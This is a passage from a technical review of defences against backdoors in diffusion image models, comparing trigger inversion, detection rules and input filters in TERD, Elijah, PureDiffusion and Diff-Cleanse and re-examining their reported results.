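To evaluate the loss, the defender has to construct x_t, which depends on the target image and on c(t), the trigger's weight at step t. The defender knows neither. Close to step T both gaps stop mattering, since c(t) is practically 1 and the target has almost vanished. TERD's first stage, trigger estimation, therefore draws t at random from the last 1 percent of the forward process and uses

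x_t = a(t) x̂_0 + b(t) ε + τ

where x̂_0 is a surrogate image, a stand-in for the target that the defender draws from standard Gaussian noise. Both noise samples share the same surrogate.

Mo and colleagues justify replacing the real target with a surrogate using a theorem about the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Let p_t be the distribution of the noisy image at timestep t when it starts from the real target, and q_t the distribution when it starts from the surrogate. The theorem states that the KL divergence between p_t and q_t never increases as t grows.

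The proof has three steps:

1. Subtract the trigger's part from x_t and divide by √ᾱ_t. What remains is x_0 + √(1/ᾱ_t − 1) ε, the original image plus ever more noise. This is Brownian motion that starts at x_0, with 1/ᾱ_t − 1 as its clock. (For TrojDiff, the proof also divides by γ.) The same shift and rescaling apply to both distributions, so the KL divergence between them stays the same.
2. The probability density of a Brownian motion spreads out according to the heat equation, and p and q both follow it.
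3. Differentiate the KL divergence with respect to the clock, s, and integrate by parts. The result is −½ E‖∇ log(p/q)‖², where the average is over p. A squared length can't be negative, so the derivative is never positive.

In plain terms, adding the same kind of noise to two images can only make them harder to tell apart.

The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, which a defender also needs to know. For a single 32×32 target image, a Gaussian surrogate and the standard 1000-step schedule, the divergence can reach 3,500 at step 100 and 126 at step 500, but it is at most 0.08 at step 990. By then the target's weight in the image is 0.007, while the noise has a weight of almost 1. The surrogate is therefore as good as the target for practical purposes at step 990, but it would not be in the middle of the process, even though the theorem holds there too.

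Estimation takes little compute because the defender can calculate x_t directly and needs only one pass through the network for each of the two noise samples. But it operates at the steps where an ideal clean network copies its input, so the loss is the same for every pattern. Any signal the first stage finds in a clean model must therefore come from real networks copying imperfectly, for instance when a large pattern pushes the input outside the training distribution.

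### Refinement with a generated target

The second stage, trigger refinement, replaces the surrogate with the defender's best guess at the real target. If τ is close to a working trigger, the model can generate the target from it. Mo and colleagues run a ten-step DDIM sampler from the current τ and treat the resulting image as x_0. The formula starts the sampler from τ without added noise. Every operation in the sampler is differentiable, so the gradient of the loss passes back through all ten steps to τ.

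The refinement loss is the average of two parts. The first repeats the comparison near step T, with the generated image in place of the surrogate. The second makes the same comparison in the first 1 percent of the forward steps, where the noisy image is almost the clean target. The defender can again ignore the trigger's weight, c(t), this time because it is close to 0. At step 10, it is about 0.001 for BadDiffusion and 0.04 for TrojDiff.

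The printed formula for the clean end can't be exactly what the program computes, because it sets x_t equal to the generated image and leaves out the noise. Both inputs would then be identical and the two predictions would cancel, leaving only ε₂ − ε₁, which doesn't depend on τ. Presumably the code adds the small amount of noise given by the forward equation, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 at step 10.

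Most of the improvement from refinement probably comes from this clean end, where the image makes up nearly the whole input. Near step T the target's weight is 0.007, so replacing the surrogate with a better image barely changes the input. A network with a single-image backdoor has been trained on its target repeatedly at the clean end, so it should be able to predict the noise added to that target almost exactly, which it can't do as well with an unfamiliar image.

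Mo and colleagues tested each stage alone on CIFAR-10. They swapped the missing stage's loss for that of the remaining one and left the other settings unchanged, so the variants differ in their losses and not in the number of updates. The figures are averages over BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion:

| | Estimation only | Refinement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance from inverted to real trigger | 21.90 | 23.56 | 18.33 |
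| Triggered inputs caught | 94.4% | 89.2% | 100% |
| Backdoored models caught | 88.9% | 77.8% | 100% |
| Clean models correctly cleared | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |

Combining estimation with refinement brings the inverted trigger only 16 percent closer to the real one than estimation alone, but it improves detection much more. With estimation alone, TERD wrongly flagged two thirds of the clean models as backdoored. TERD's model detection depends on the inverted trigger being close to zero in a clean model, so estimation probably leaves a sizeable pattern there, as the copying argument would predict. Refinement alone cleared every clean model but missed more than a fifth of the backdoored ones. Mo and colleagues attribute refinement's weakness to the long chain of passes through the network, which makes the optimisation hard when it starts from random noise.

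The search runs 3,000 updates of estimation and 1,000 of refinement. Each refinement update takes more computation because it includes the ten sampling steps. On an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics card, the whole search took 11 minutes for a BadDiffusion model, 15 for TrojDiff and 24 for VillanDiffusion. Training the same models from scratch took 30 to 54 hours.

Refinement can go wrong if estimation ends too far from a working trigger. The sampler then produces some ordinary picture, and the second stage fits τ to the wrong target. Truong and Le note that TERD assumes the estimated trigger can produce the target, and they report that it does poorly on difficult pairs of trigger and target. When Mo and colleagues argue against detecting backdoors from generated images, they acknowledge that inverted triggers sometimes fail to produce the target in hard cases, but their own refinement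 stage relies on an inverted trigger to produce it.

PureDiffusion's denoising-consistency loss makes the same subtraction, but it takes the noisy image x_t from the suspect model's own denoising. TERD constructs x_t from a formula and needs a surrogate for the target. PureDiffusion needs neither a surrogate nor a guess about c(t), but its chain of gradients is longer.

### Searching for images that look alike

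Diff-Cleanse starts from the behaviour that a user would notice. If a model turns every noise sample that contains a certain pattern into much the same picture, that pattern probably activates something. Jiang and colleagues turn this into a search:

1. Draw a batch of noise samples and a random starting pattern τ, both from the standard normal distribution.
2. Add τ to every sample and run the sampler all the way to finished images.
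3. Convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.
4. Measure how alike the embeddings are, and adjust τ to make them more alike.

The measure is cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when the embeddings u and v point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The gradient passes back through CLIP and then through the sampling steps to τ. Jiang and colleagues use Adam with a learning rate of 0.1 for at most 100 updates. On CIFAR-10 models, the search took 2 to 8.5 minutes on an NVIDIA V100, an older card than the A100.

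This calculation uses neither the shift scale nor individual noise predictions. Comparing CLIP embeddings instead of pixels also matters when the target is a class. Two photographs of horses may have few matching pixels, but their CLIP embeddings are similar because both show a horse. The difference in similarity between triggered and untriggered outputs should be smaller for a model that generates only faces, because its outputs have similar content even without a trigger.

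Jiang and colleagues call the method black-box trigger inversion. The name fits in that the search doesn't depend on the attacker's formulas or on how the trigger shows up inside the network. But "black-box" usually means that a method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and Diff-Cleanse also needs the network's weights to backpropagate through the sampler.

### Natural triggers

Similarity is an imperfect goal because a pattern can achieve it without any backdoor. Jiang and colleagues found that clean models also have patterns that make all their outputs alike, which they call natural triggers. One might arise when a very strong pattern overwhelms the random noise and moves the input far from anything the model saw in training, so that the model returns the same useless image every time.

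In a clean model, the search finds a natural trigger and the defender wrongly concludes that the model has a backdoor. In a backdoored model, the search may stop at a natural trigger and never find the attacker's.

Natural triggers tend to produce blank images or noise, while an attacker normally wants a recognisable picture. Diff-Cleanse separates the two using entropy, which measures how evenly an image's pixels are spread over the possible values. An image of a single colour has an entropy of zero. If all 256 brightness levels are equally common, as they nearly are in some kinds of noise, the entropy is 8 bits, the maximum. Most ordinary pictures fall in between, so Diff-Cleanse adds an entropy loss that steers the search away from both extremes.

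In three sets of tests, adding the entropy loss raised detection accuracy from 0.65 to 1.00, from 0.51 to 0.97 and from 0.75 to 1.00. Similarity alone is therefore nearly useless for detecting a backdoor, at least in the second set, where it classified barely half of the models correctly. The ablation measured only detection accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the search with the entropy loss finds the attacker's own trigger.

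One of Jiang and colleagues' examples shows that the search can find a trigger other than the attacker's. They ran it on a TrojDiff model whose trigger was a 3×3 white block and whose target was Mickey Mouse. The inverted trigger produced varied images that all had the same coloured square in the lower right corner, rather than Mickey Mouse. They regard this as a second backdoor in the model and argue that such a repeated feature would still alert a user. It would, but a defender could mistake the square for the attacker's target.

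### What each search takes for granted

None of the four methods is free of assumptions about the attack. They make them in different places:

| Method | What the search compares | Assumption about the trigger's strength | Assumption about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | The first noise prediction and the candidate | Half of the trigger appears in the prediction | None |
| PureDiffusion, first loss | Early noise predictions and the candidate | The scale follows a formula for the attack, or a measurement with a surrogate trigger | None |
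| PureDiffusion, second loss | Early noise predictions for two noise samples | None | A single image |
| TERD | Noise predictions for two noise samples, at both ends of the process | Full strength near step T, almost none near step 0 | The candidate can already generate it during refinement |
| Diff-Cleanse | Finished images | None | Similar images that are neither blank nor noise |

TERD's assumption about strength is the mildest in the third column. An attack of this type has to start from the clean target and end with the full trigger in the noise, whatever it does in between. TERD also assumes that a(t) and b(t), the weights of the image and of the noise, are those of the normal forward process. Mo and colleagues describe their loss as a unified expression for all current attacks. It covers the three they model, but it would not cover an attack that also changed the noise schedule of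 the backdoor process.

TrojDiff shrinks the noise by the blending factor γ. Mo and colleagues optimise γ together with the trigger when the attack is TrojDiff, and fix it at 1 for the other two attacks. The loss is the same for every attack, but the defender has to either know which attack to expect or run the search both ways and compare the results.

Diff-Cleanse searches for the trigger by examining finished images, so it can succeed only if the sampler lets the backdoor work. TrojDiff's backdoor needs the attacker's modified sampler, so Diff-Cleanse derives a substitute from its own forward process, which adds the trigger at BadDiffusion's rate and shrinks the noise as TrojDiff does. In this substitute, the candidate τ replaces the attacker's r. The substitute doesn't match TrojDiff exactly, because TrojDiff adds the trigger faster than BadDiffusion does.

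## How good are the recovered triggers, and how good must they be?

Researchers judge an inverted trigger τ by how close it is to the real trigger r or by whether it activates the backdoor. They measure closeness with the L2 distance ‖τ − r‖, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. They measure whether τ works with the attack success rate (ASR) when τ replaces r. In practice, a defender can't run either test, because the first requires the real trigger and the second requires the target.

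The two measures often disagree, and only the two PureDiffusion papers report both for their inverted triggers.

### Closeness to the real trigger

Mo and colleagues measured how far each recovered trigger was from the true one. On CIFAR-10, averaged over six settings for each attack, TERD came closer than Elijah on every attack. Truong and Le reran both methods for the 2025 version of PureDiffusion. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from Mo and colleagues, and the last three give the rerun's results on the attacks' default triggers.

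| Attack | Elijah | TERD | Elijah, rerun | TERD, rerun | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 32.90 | 20.69 | 34.61 | 18.32 | 16.80 |
| TrojDiff | 22.60 | 4.26 | 24.75 | 4.88 | 6.02 |
| VillanDiffusion | 43.03 | 30.03 | 39.64 | 27.50 | 25.54 |

The two groups' figures agree well and are easier to read as an error per pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so dividing a distance by √3072, or 55.4, gives the typical error on a scale from −1 to 1. In Mo and colleagues' figures, TERD recovers a good copy of the trigger only for TrojDiff, where its error is 0.08, compared with 0.37 for BadDiffusion and 0.54 for VillanDiffusion.

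Distances for different attacks are hard to compare because the triggers differ in size. At TrojDiff's usual blending factor of 0.6, the attacker adds only 40 percent of the trigger image, so the trigger's length is at most 0.4 × 55.4 = 22.2. An all-zero pattern would therefore be at most 22.2 away from the real trigger. Elijah's average distance on TrojDiff is 22.60, so by this measure its recovered triggers are no better on average than an all-zero pattern.

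### Power to activate the backdoor

Jiang and colleagues measured ASR instead. They generated 1,000 images per trigger and counted an image as a match if its MSE from the target was below 0.001.

| Attack and model | Elijah's triggers | Diff-Cleanse's triggers |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VillanDiffusion, deterministic samplers, CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
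| VillanDiffusion, deterministic samplers, CelebA-HQ | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| VillanDiffusion, NCSN, CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| VillanDiffusion, latent model, CelebA-HQ | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojDiff, single image | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojDiff, class inside the training data | – | 0.71 |
| TrojDiff, class outside the training data | – | 0.73 |

Elijah's triggers fail mainly on VillanDiffusion. Elijah's constant of 0.5 is wrong for the deterministic samplers, but it is also wrong for TrojDiff, where the triggers worked every time. The same kind of triggers looked worthless when judged by their distance from the true trigger, although the two research groups tested different models.

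Diff-Cleanse's shortfall on classes inside the training data may come partly from the measurement, because the classifier that identifies matches on CelebA is only 80 percent accurate on real test images. In Jiang and colleagues' ablation, adding the entropy loss raised the recovered triggers' ASR from 0.61 to 0.92 on BadDiffusion, from 0.44 to 0.91 on VillanDiffusion and from 0.61 to 0.84 on TrojDiff.

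### Triggers that are hard to invert

For the 2024 version of PureDiffusion, Truong and Le planted BadDiffusion backdoors in CIFAR-10 models using ten trigger-target pairs. The stop-sign triggers were 14 and 18 pixels wide.

| Trigger and target | ASR, real trigger | ASR, Elijah | ASR, PureDiffusion | Distance, Elijah | Distance, PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign 14, hat | 87.5% | 50% | 87.5% | 39.65 | 38.77 |
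| Stop sign 18, hat | 75% | 0% | 68.75% | 39.73 | 33.51 |
| Heart, hat | 87.5% | 56.25% | 68.75% | 33.67 | 31.18 |
| Tree, hat | 100% | 56.25% | 87.5% | 35.76 | 30.60 |
| Warning sign 1, hat | 87.5% | 18.75% | 87.5% | 35.68 | 34.18 |
| House, hat | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 32.16 | 27.59 |
| Tree, cat | 100% | 25% | 100% | 41.90 | 34.03 |
| House, cat | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28.89 | 26.86 |
| Warning sign 1, cat | 62.5% | 93.75% | 100% | 29.88 | 31.71 |
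| Warning sign 2, cat | 87.5% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 34.44 | 31.57 |

Every success rate is a multiple of 1/16, which suggests that each was measured on 16 images. With so few images, 14 matches out of 16 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 64 to 97 percent. The gaps are far too wide to be chance for the larger stop sign and for the two warning signs with Elijah's worst scores, but the difference between 11 and 9 matches for the heart could easily be chance.

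Truong and Le write that PureDiffusion's triggers are closer to the real ones in all test cases. But the first warning sign paired with the cat is an exception, with a distance of 31.71 for PureDiffusion and 29.88 for Elijah.

Averaged over the ten pairs, PureDiffusion's triggers are only 9 percent closer to the real triggers than Elijah's are, yet they work 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Elijah's. The real triggers also average 89 percent. One of Elijah's triggers, at a distance of about 34 from the real one, works in 2 images out of 16, while one of PureDiffusion's at nearly the same distance works in all 16.

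The 2025 version of PureDiffusion covers eight of these pairs again. Its second loss, which compares two noise samples, reduced the average distance on ordinary DDPM-type models from 32 to 17.5, making the recovered triggers much better copies. The average ASR stayed at about 90 percent.

Truong and Le also ran TERD on these pairs. For three of them, its triggers lay about 13 from the real ones and worked 94 to 97 percent of the time. For the other five, they lay about 40 away and never worked. This is consistent with TERD's refinement stage, which can improve a trigger that already produces the target but otherwise fits the trigger to the wrong picture. On the three pairs where TERD succeeded, Elijah's triggers were more than twice as far from the real ones but worked only two to four percentage points less often.

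On score-based models, the closer trigger is sometimes less effective. With the tree and the hat, TERD's trigger was closer than Elijah's (28 against 38) but worked less often (47 percent against 59). The same happened with two other pairs. PureDiffusion had the highest ASR on all eight pairs, ranging from 56 percent for the second warning sign to nearly 100 for the stop signs.

Truong and Le chose these triggers to challenge existing defences, so the averages don't predict how Elijah and TERD would do against a typical attack. It is also unclear what makes a trigger hard to recover. TERD failed completely on the first warning sign with the hat as the target but reached 97 percent with the cat, so the trigger's shape can't be the whole explanation. Chance in the search may also matter. Elijah's ASR for the first warning sign with the hat was 18.75 percent in the 2024 paper and 78 percent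 in the 2025 one, and that gap is too large to be due to a sample size of 16. An and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues ran their searches only once per model, so their results don't show how much the outcome depends on the random start.

Low poison rates also make inversion harder. Truong and Le varied the rate from 10 to 50 percent, using the smaller stop sign as the trigger and the hat as the target. Near 10 percent, Elijah and TERD could hardly recover a working trigger, while PureDiffusion's ASR stayed relatively high. All three methods improved as the rate rose. However, the test covered only this trigger-target pair, on which Elijah and TERD had already done badly in the main comparison. Mo and colleagues report that TERD still detected backdoors at a poison rate of 2 percent.

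### Why a poor likeness can still work

An and colleagues took the mismatch between inverted and real triggers as a sign that the backdoor is imprecise. Jiang and colleagues say a backdoor creates a "trigger space", a family of patterns that activate it. Their inverted versions of the glasses and the stop sign look nothing like the originals but still activate the backdoor.

The idealised network used earlier to analyse Elijah's loss shows how large this family can be. It treats each input as either clean noise or triggered noise, whichever is more likely. On average over the noise, an input with pattern τ counts as triggered if τ is nearer to r than to zero, which means

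τ · r > ½ ‖r‖².

This condition depends only on the component of τ along r. Adding a pattern perpendicular to r can make the distance arbitrarily large without changing the condition, because the network predicts the extra pattern as part of the noise. Distance therefore counts many differences that don't affect the backdoor.

A real network can tolerate only a limited amount of extra pattern, since a large one pushes the input outside anything seen in training. It must tolerate some, though, because near step T, BadDiffusion's triggered training inputs contain noise with a standard deviation of about 1 in every pixel value, which is larger than all the typical errors above for that attack.

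BadDiffusion's training probably widens the family further, because it pastes the trigger onto many different clean images and the network has to respond to what those images share. The bare pattern that the attacker later adds to the noise is not necessarily the family's most effective member.

Some inverted triggers work better than the attacker's own. In the 2024 results, this happened with one pair out of ten, the first warning sign with the cat, where PureDiffusion's trigger worked in all 16 images and the real one in 10. Elijah's trigger worked in 15, so the attacker's trigger was unusually weak there. In 2025, Truong and Le reported that inverted triggers beat the real ones in nearly half of the cases they tested. They suggest this is because inverted triggers contain less visual detail, which makes the pattern easier for the network to recognise. Trigger inversion could therefore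 help attackers as well as defenders.

### Does repair need a good trigger?

How good a recovered trigger must be depends on what the defender does with it. Similarity to the real trigger matters most for TERD's input filter, which compares incoming noise with the recovered trigger itself. A defender who wants to see the backdoor's target needs a trigger that makes the model generate it. Repair might require less, since the recovered trigger only has to lead to the parts of the network that carry the backdoor.

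Jiang and colleagues tested this for Diff-Cleanse, which uses the inverted trigger to choose which channels (groups of weights that each produce one feature map) to prune. They repaired models using inverted triggers of varying strength, judged by how much the resulting images resembled one another. Even when the inverted trigger was weak, the real trigger's ASR was close to zero after pruning.

This is plausible if the patterns in the family pass through the same channels. Even a weak trigger would then identify the right channels, and removing them would disable the whole family. The trigger does help, since the backdoor stayed largely intact when Jiang and colleagues pruned 2 percent of the channels without one. A weak trigger, which produces the target only occasionally, probably still contains part of what the backdoor responds to, but a natural trigger, which also exists in clean models,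 might not use the attacker's channels at all.

Elijah's repair may be less forgiving of an inexact trigger. It retrains the network to give the same prediction for noise with the inverted trigger as for plain noise, but only for that one pattern and only at the first denoising step. The objective doesn't directly address the other patterns in the family, so they can survive the repair. When An and colleagues ran it without clean images, the attacker's trigger stopped working within 20 updates, but a new search found a different trigger that still produced the target. They added ordinary training on clean images to address this.

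A trigger with an ASR of zero is a more serious problem. If the pattern lies outside the family, retraining on it does not directly train the network to change its response to the real trigger. Jiang and colleagues report that Elijah's triggers never worked on latent models attacked with VillanDiffusion, yet An and colleagues report that Elijah removed the backdoor completely from such models.

Both results could be right. An and colleagues, working with different copies of the models, may have recovered better triggers, or the repair may work for some reason other than trigger quality. Clean training alone can't be that reason, since An and colleagues found that it leaves the backdoor in place. Repeating Jiang and colleagues' test with Elijah's repair, using triggers from strong to useless, would help show which explanation is right. Jiang and colleagues compared Diff-Cleanse's repair only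 with another pruning method.

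## How does a defender decide that a model or an input is backdoored?

Trigger inversion returns a pattern even when the model is clean, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether that pattern activates a backdoor. Elijah and Diff-Cleanse add the pattern to random noise, generate a batch of images and check whether they are suspiciously alike. TERD examines the pattern itself, and the 2025 version of PureDiffusion combines both kinds of evidence. TERD also uses the inverted trigger to screen individual noise inputs.

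### Judging the images

Elijah generates 16 images with the inverted trigger and computes two numbers from them. The uniformity score is the average distance between two images in the batch:

S = average of ‖x_i − x_j‖ over all pairs with i ≠ j

Despite its name, the uniformity score S is low when the images are alike. If all 16 show the same hat, S is close to zero. The other number, the total variation loss, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for noise and low for a smooth picture. An and colleagues include it because an attacker's target is unlikely to be noise, while an inverted trigger usually pushes a clean model outside its training distribution, where its images get worse. Low values of both numbers point to a backdoor.

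A defender who has examples of backdoored models can train a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, on these two numbers. The examples can come from attacks other than the one the defender wants to detect. An and colleagues always trained the forest on attacks other than the one they were testing it on.

A defender who has only clean models uses a threshold instead. They compute the score for each clean model and set the threshold so that 5 percent of the scores fall below it. Any suspect model that scores below the threshold counts as backdoored. An and colleagues used 80 percent of their 151 clean models for this step, so only about six scores lay below the threshold, and a few unusual models could shift it noticeably. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, if one downloaded model in a hundred had a backdoor, the defender would get about five false alarms for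 every real detection.

On 296 backdoored models and the remaining clean ones, the random forest was 100 percent accurate for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion and 98.4 percent accurate for TrojDiff. The uniformity threshold alone was 92 to 100 percent accurate, and the total variation threshold alone was 96 to 100 percent accurate. But each test set contained only about 30 clean models, so even a detector that made no mistakes on them could raise false alarms on up to about 10 percent of clean models in general.

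Diff-Cleanse needs no reference models. It measures how alike the images are with the Max Similarity Cluster Ratio (MSCR), the share of generated images that belong to the largest group of similar ones. Two images count as similar if the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings is above 0.9, and the model counts as backdoored if the MSCR reaches 0.5. For a CIFAR-10 model, Jiang and colleagues generate 100 images at a time, so about 50 of them have to be alike. (Their printed formula divides the number of similar pairs by the number of images, which can give values far above 1, so the program presumably computes the share that the name describes.)

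Diff-Cleanse computes the MSCR after every update of the trigger search and stops as soon as the score exceeds 0.5. A clean model is therefore tested up to 100 times, and one score above 0.5 is enough for a false alarm. This may be one reason the search did so badly without its entropy loss, since any natural trigger found along the way would end the search.

The similarity threshold also depends on the kind of target the attack uses, which the defender can't know in advance. The paper's main text gives 0.9 for all experiments, but the appendix gives 0.75 for attacks whose target is a class. Using 0.75 for every model would make false alarms more likely. With these settings, Jiang and colleagues report 97 percent accuracy for VillanDiffusion on CIFAR-10 with deterministic samplers and 100 percent for every other group, across a total of 177 clean and 196 backdoored models.

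### Judging the trigger

Because class targets vary and poor inverted triggers may miss the target, Mo and colleagues avoid generated images and measure how far the inverted trigger would shift the starting noise. Clean noise has mean 0 and variance 1 in every pixel value, and noise with the inverted trigger τ has mean τ_i and variance γ² in pixel value i. The KL divergence between these two distributions is

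d_i = ½ (τ_i² + γ² − 1 − ln γ²)

For BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, γ is 1, so this reduces to τ_i²/2. TERD summarises the d_i by their mean M and variance V over all pixel values.

Consider a 14×14 patch of value 1 on a 32×32 image, with zeros elsewhere. The patch covers 196 of the 1,024 pixels, or 19.1 percent. Inside it d_i is 0.5, and outside it d_i is 0, which gives

M = 0.191 × 0.5 ≈ 0.096

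V = 0.191 × 0.809 × 0.5² ≈ 0.039

When γ is 1, the mean M equals ‖τ‖² divided by twice the number of pixel values, so it depends only on the length of the trigger. If the attacker spread the same length evenly over the whole image, every pixel value would be about 0.44 and M would still be 0.096, but the variance V would drop to zero. The variance therefore helps reveal triggers confined to a small area.

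TrojDiff's whole-image triggers mainly affect the mean. At the usual blending factor of 0.6, the weaker noise contributes 0.19 to every d_i, and the trigger image adds at most 0.08. M is therefore at least twice as large as for the patch, while V is close to zero.

TERD's search should end near zero in a clean model, so M and V should both be small. Mo and colleagues compute M and V for 100 clean models and flag a suspect model if either number is more than three standard deviations above the clean average. If the clean scores follow a normal distribution, this three-sigma rule flags no more than about 0.3 percent of clean models. As an alternative, they trained a one-layer neural network on 5 clean models and 50 backdoored ones. The backdoored models all had the same BadDiffusion backdoor, with a grey box as the trigger and a hat as the target.

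In tests on 100 clean models and 120 backdoored ones per attack, both versions classified every model correctly. M and V are averages over pixel values, so they don't depend directly on image size. Mo and colleagues reused the CIFAR-10 network and thresholds on CelebA and CelebA-HQ models, and again classified every model correctly. Reusing them means defenders don't have to train 100 clean models of high-resolution faces to set a threshold, which few could do.

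The rule also worked for triggers as small as 4×4 pixels. For an exact copy of such a trigger with value 1, M is only 0.008 and V is 0.004. If the inverted triggers had similar values, the clean models must have had even lower ones.

### Combining the two kinds of evidence

PureDiffusion's 2025 version flags a model if either of two tests does. One is TERD's comparison of the inverted trigger with those from clean models. The other resembles Elijah's uniformity score, but Truong and Le compare the suspect model with itself. They measure the average distance between images generated without the trigger, S_0, and with it, S_τ, and flag the model if

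S_0 ≥ 5 S_τ

This ratio adjusts for how varied the model's normal images are, so a defender doesn't need separate thresholds for faces and for mixed photographs.

The factor of 5 is hard to meet if the trigger sometimes fails. Suppose a share p of the images are copies of the target and the rest are ordinary pictures. Then about p² of the pairs are two copies, with distance zero, and the other pairs are roughly as far apart as usual. S_τ is therefore about (1 − p²) S_0, and the defender flags the model only if p is at least 0.89.

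Failures were apparently less damaging than this in Truong and Le's experiments. PureDiffusion's inverted trigger for the second warning sign and the cat had an ASR of 79 percent, but the average distance between its images was only 0.0009. One of Elijah's triggers had an ASR of 12 percent and a distance of 0.57. Most of PureDiffusion's images that missed the target must have been near-copies of the cat that fell just short of the criterion for a match.

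The two tests fail in different situations. Truong and Le planted backdoors with three targets each, which makes the triggered images more varied. The image test then detected only 52 percent of the backdoored models, compared with 97 percent for the trigger test. When the attacker made the trigger resemble ordinary noise, the trigger test did worse, but the image test detected 97 percent. Together, the tests detected 97 or 98 percent in both situations.

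However, the reported false alarms don't fit the rule. If the combined test flags a model whenever either part does, it must raise at least as many false alarms as each part alone. For the backdoors with three targets, the image test cleared 93.2 percent of clean models and the trigger test cleared 98.8 percent, so the combined test can clear at most 93.2 percent, but Truong and Le report 98.9 percent. Either the figures come from different runs or the program combines the tests in some other way.

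### Screening a single input

TERD's input filter lets a service keep using a backdoored model and refuse only suspicious inputs. It compares how likely an input is under the clean noise distribution and under one centred on the inverted trigger.

When γ is 1, the comparison is simple. For an input x, the log-likelihood under the triggered distribution minus that under the clean one is

−½‖x − τ‖² + ½‖x‖² = x·τ − ½‖τ‖²

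TERD therefore rejects the input if x·τ is greater than ½‖τ‖².

Suppose first that the inverted trigger is exactly the real trigger r. For clean noise ε, the product ε·r has mean 0 and standard deviation ‖r‖. For triggered noise, the mean is ‖r‖² and the standard deviation is the same. The cut-off, ½‖r‖², is halfway between the two means and ‖r‖/2 standard deviations from each. The rates of false alarms and of missed triggers are therefore both

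Φ(−‖r‖/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The 14×14 patch of value 1 has a length of 24.2, which gives an error rate of about 4 × 10⁻³⁴. The formula therefore predicts a perfect result on the 50,000 noise samples that Mo and colleagues tested. The test is so reliable because it adds up the evidence from all 588 values in the patch.

A 4×4 patch of value 1 is less clear-cut, with a length of 6.9 and an error rate of 0.027 percent, or about 13 mistakes in 50,000. Mo and colleagues report 100.00 percent for this size too, averaged over the three attacks, so their triggers were probably stronger than this one.

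With an imperfect inverted trigger, the false-alarm rate is Φ(−‖τ‖/2) and the share of triggered inputs that the filter misses is

Φ( (‖τ − r‖² − ‖r‖²) / (2‖τ‖) )

The filter catches more than half of the triggered inputs only if τ is closer to r than an all-zero pattern is. For the 14×14 patch, TERD's average distance on BadDiffusion, 20.69, meets this condition. If τ is also about as long as r, the filter misses about 1 triggered input in 2,000. At Elijah's average distance of 32.90, it would miss nearly all of them.

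A pattern can therefore activate the backdoor but be useless as a filter. Adding a component perpendicular to r does not affect the idealised network, but it makes τ longer, which raises the filter's cut-off without changing the average score of a triggered input.

TERD's result on VillanDiffusion is harder to explain. Mo and colleagues report that the filter caught every triggered input, even though the average distance was 30.03. According to the formula, this is possible only if the real triggers were longer than 30 on average, but a 14×14 patch with values between −1 and 1 can't be that long. Mo and colleagues ran VillanDiffusion on EDM, a diffusion model that normally starts from much stronger noise than a DDPM does, so they may have measured those triggers on a different scale.

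The check takes less than 0.003 seconds per input on an NVIDIA A100, so a service could run it on every request. But it offers no protection if an attacker can insert the trigger after the check.

Some input checks need no trigger inversion. *DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) measures the KL divergence between the histogram of an input's pixel values and that of clean Gaussian noise, and rejects the input if the divergence is more than three standard deviations above the average for clean samples. Sui and colleagues report that this caught 100 percent of the triggers used in existing attacks. That is plausible for TrojDiff's whole-image triggers, since at γ = 0.6 the average squared pixel value is at most 0.52, while in clean noise it stays within a few hundredths of 1. But a histogram ignores where the pixels are. A 4×4 patch of value 1 raises the average pixel value by 0.016, which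 is less than the normal variation between clean samples, whereas a filter designed for the known trigger would miss the patch only 0.027 percent of the time. Sui and colleagues did not study patches separately because they consider them easier to see. According to Jiang and colleagues, another method, UFID, perturbs the input and examines how sensitive the output is. Truong and Le object that DisDet and UFID both need a set of candidate triggers, but DisDet's score requires only the suspect input and some clean noise.

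### Why the published accuracies disagree

Three groups have rerun Elijah's detector, each while presenting a competing method. Only Jiang and colleagues came close to the original results, and only for some of the attacks:

| Attack | Elijah's own paper, accuracy | Diff-Cleanse's rerun, accuracy | TERD's rerun, clean cleared / backdoored caught | PureDiffusion's rerun, clean cleared / backdoored caught |
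|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100% | 100% | 100% / 52% | 47% / 89% |
| TrojDiff | 98% | 100% (single-image targets) | 0% / 100% | 87% / 43% |
| VillanDiffusion | 100% | 50–100% | 3% / 62% | 60% / 12% |

In TERD's rerun, Mo and colleagues count clean models as the positives, so the true positive rate is the share of clean models that the detector clears. Truong and Le use the same term for the share of backdoored models that the detector catches. Elijah's true negative rate of 100 percent on TrojDiff in TERD's rerun therefore means that it caught every backdoored model. It also flagged every clean model as backdoored.

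The reruns of Elijah's detector contradict each other as well as the original paper. For BadDiffusion, Mo and colleagues found no false alarms and many missed backdoors, while Truong and Le found the reverse. If poor inverted triggers were the only problem, both groups should have seen the same kind of error. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how each group trained or calibrated the detector.

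An and colleagues trained their random forest on about 120 clean models and on backdoored models from several attacks. Mo and colleagues describe only one training set for their rerun, the 5 clean and 50 backdoored models that they used for TERD. Because ten out of eleven models in that set are backdoored, a forest trained on it will tend to flag any unfamiliar model, which could explain the many false alarms on TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. The narrow training set could also explain the BadDiffusion result. All 50 backdoored training models used the grey box as their trigger, as did half of the BadDiffusion test models. A forest that flagged only grey-box models would catch 50 percent, close to the reported 51.7 percent.

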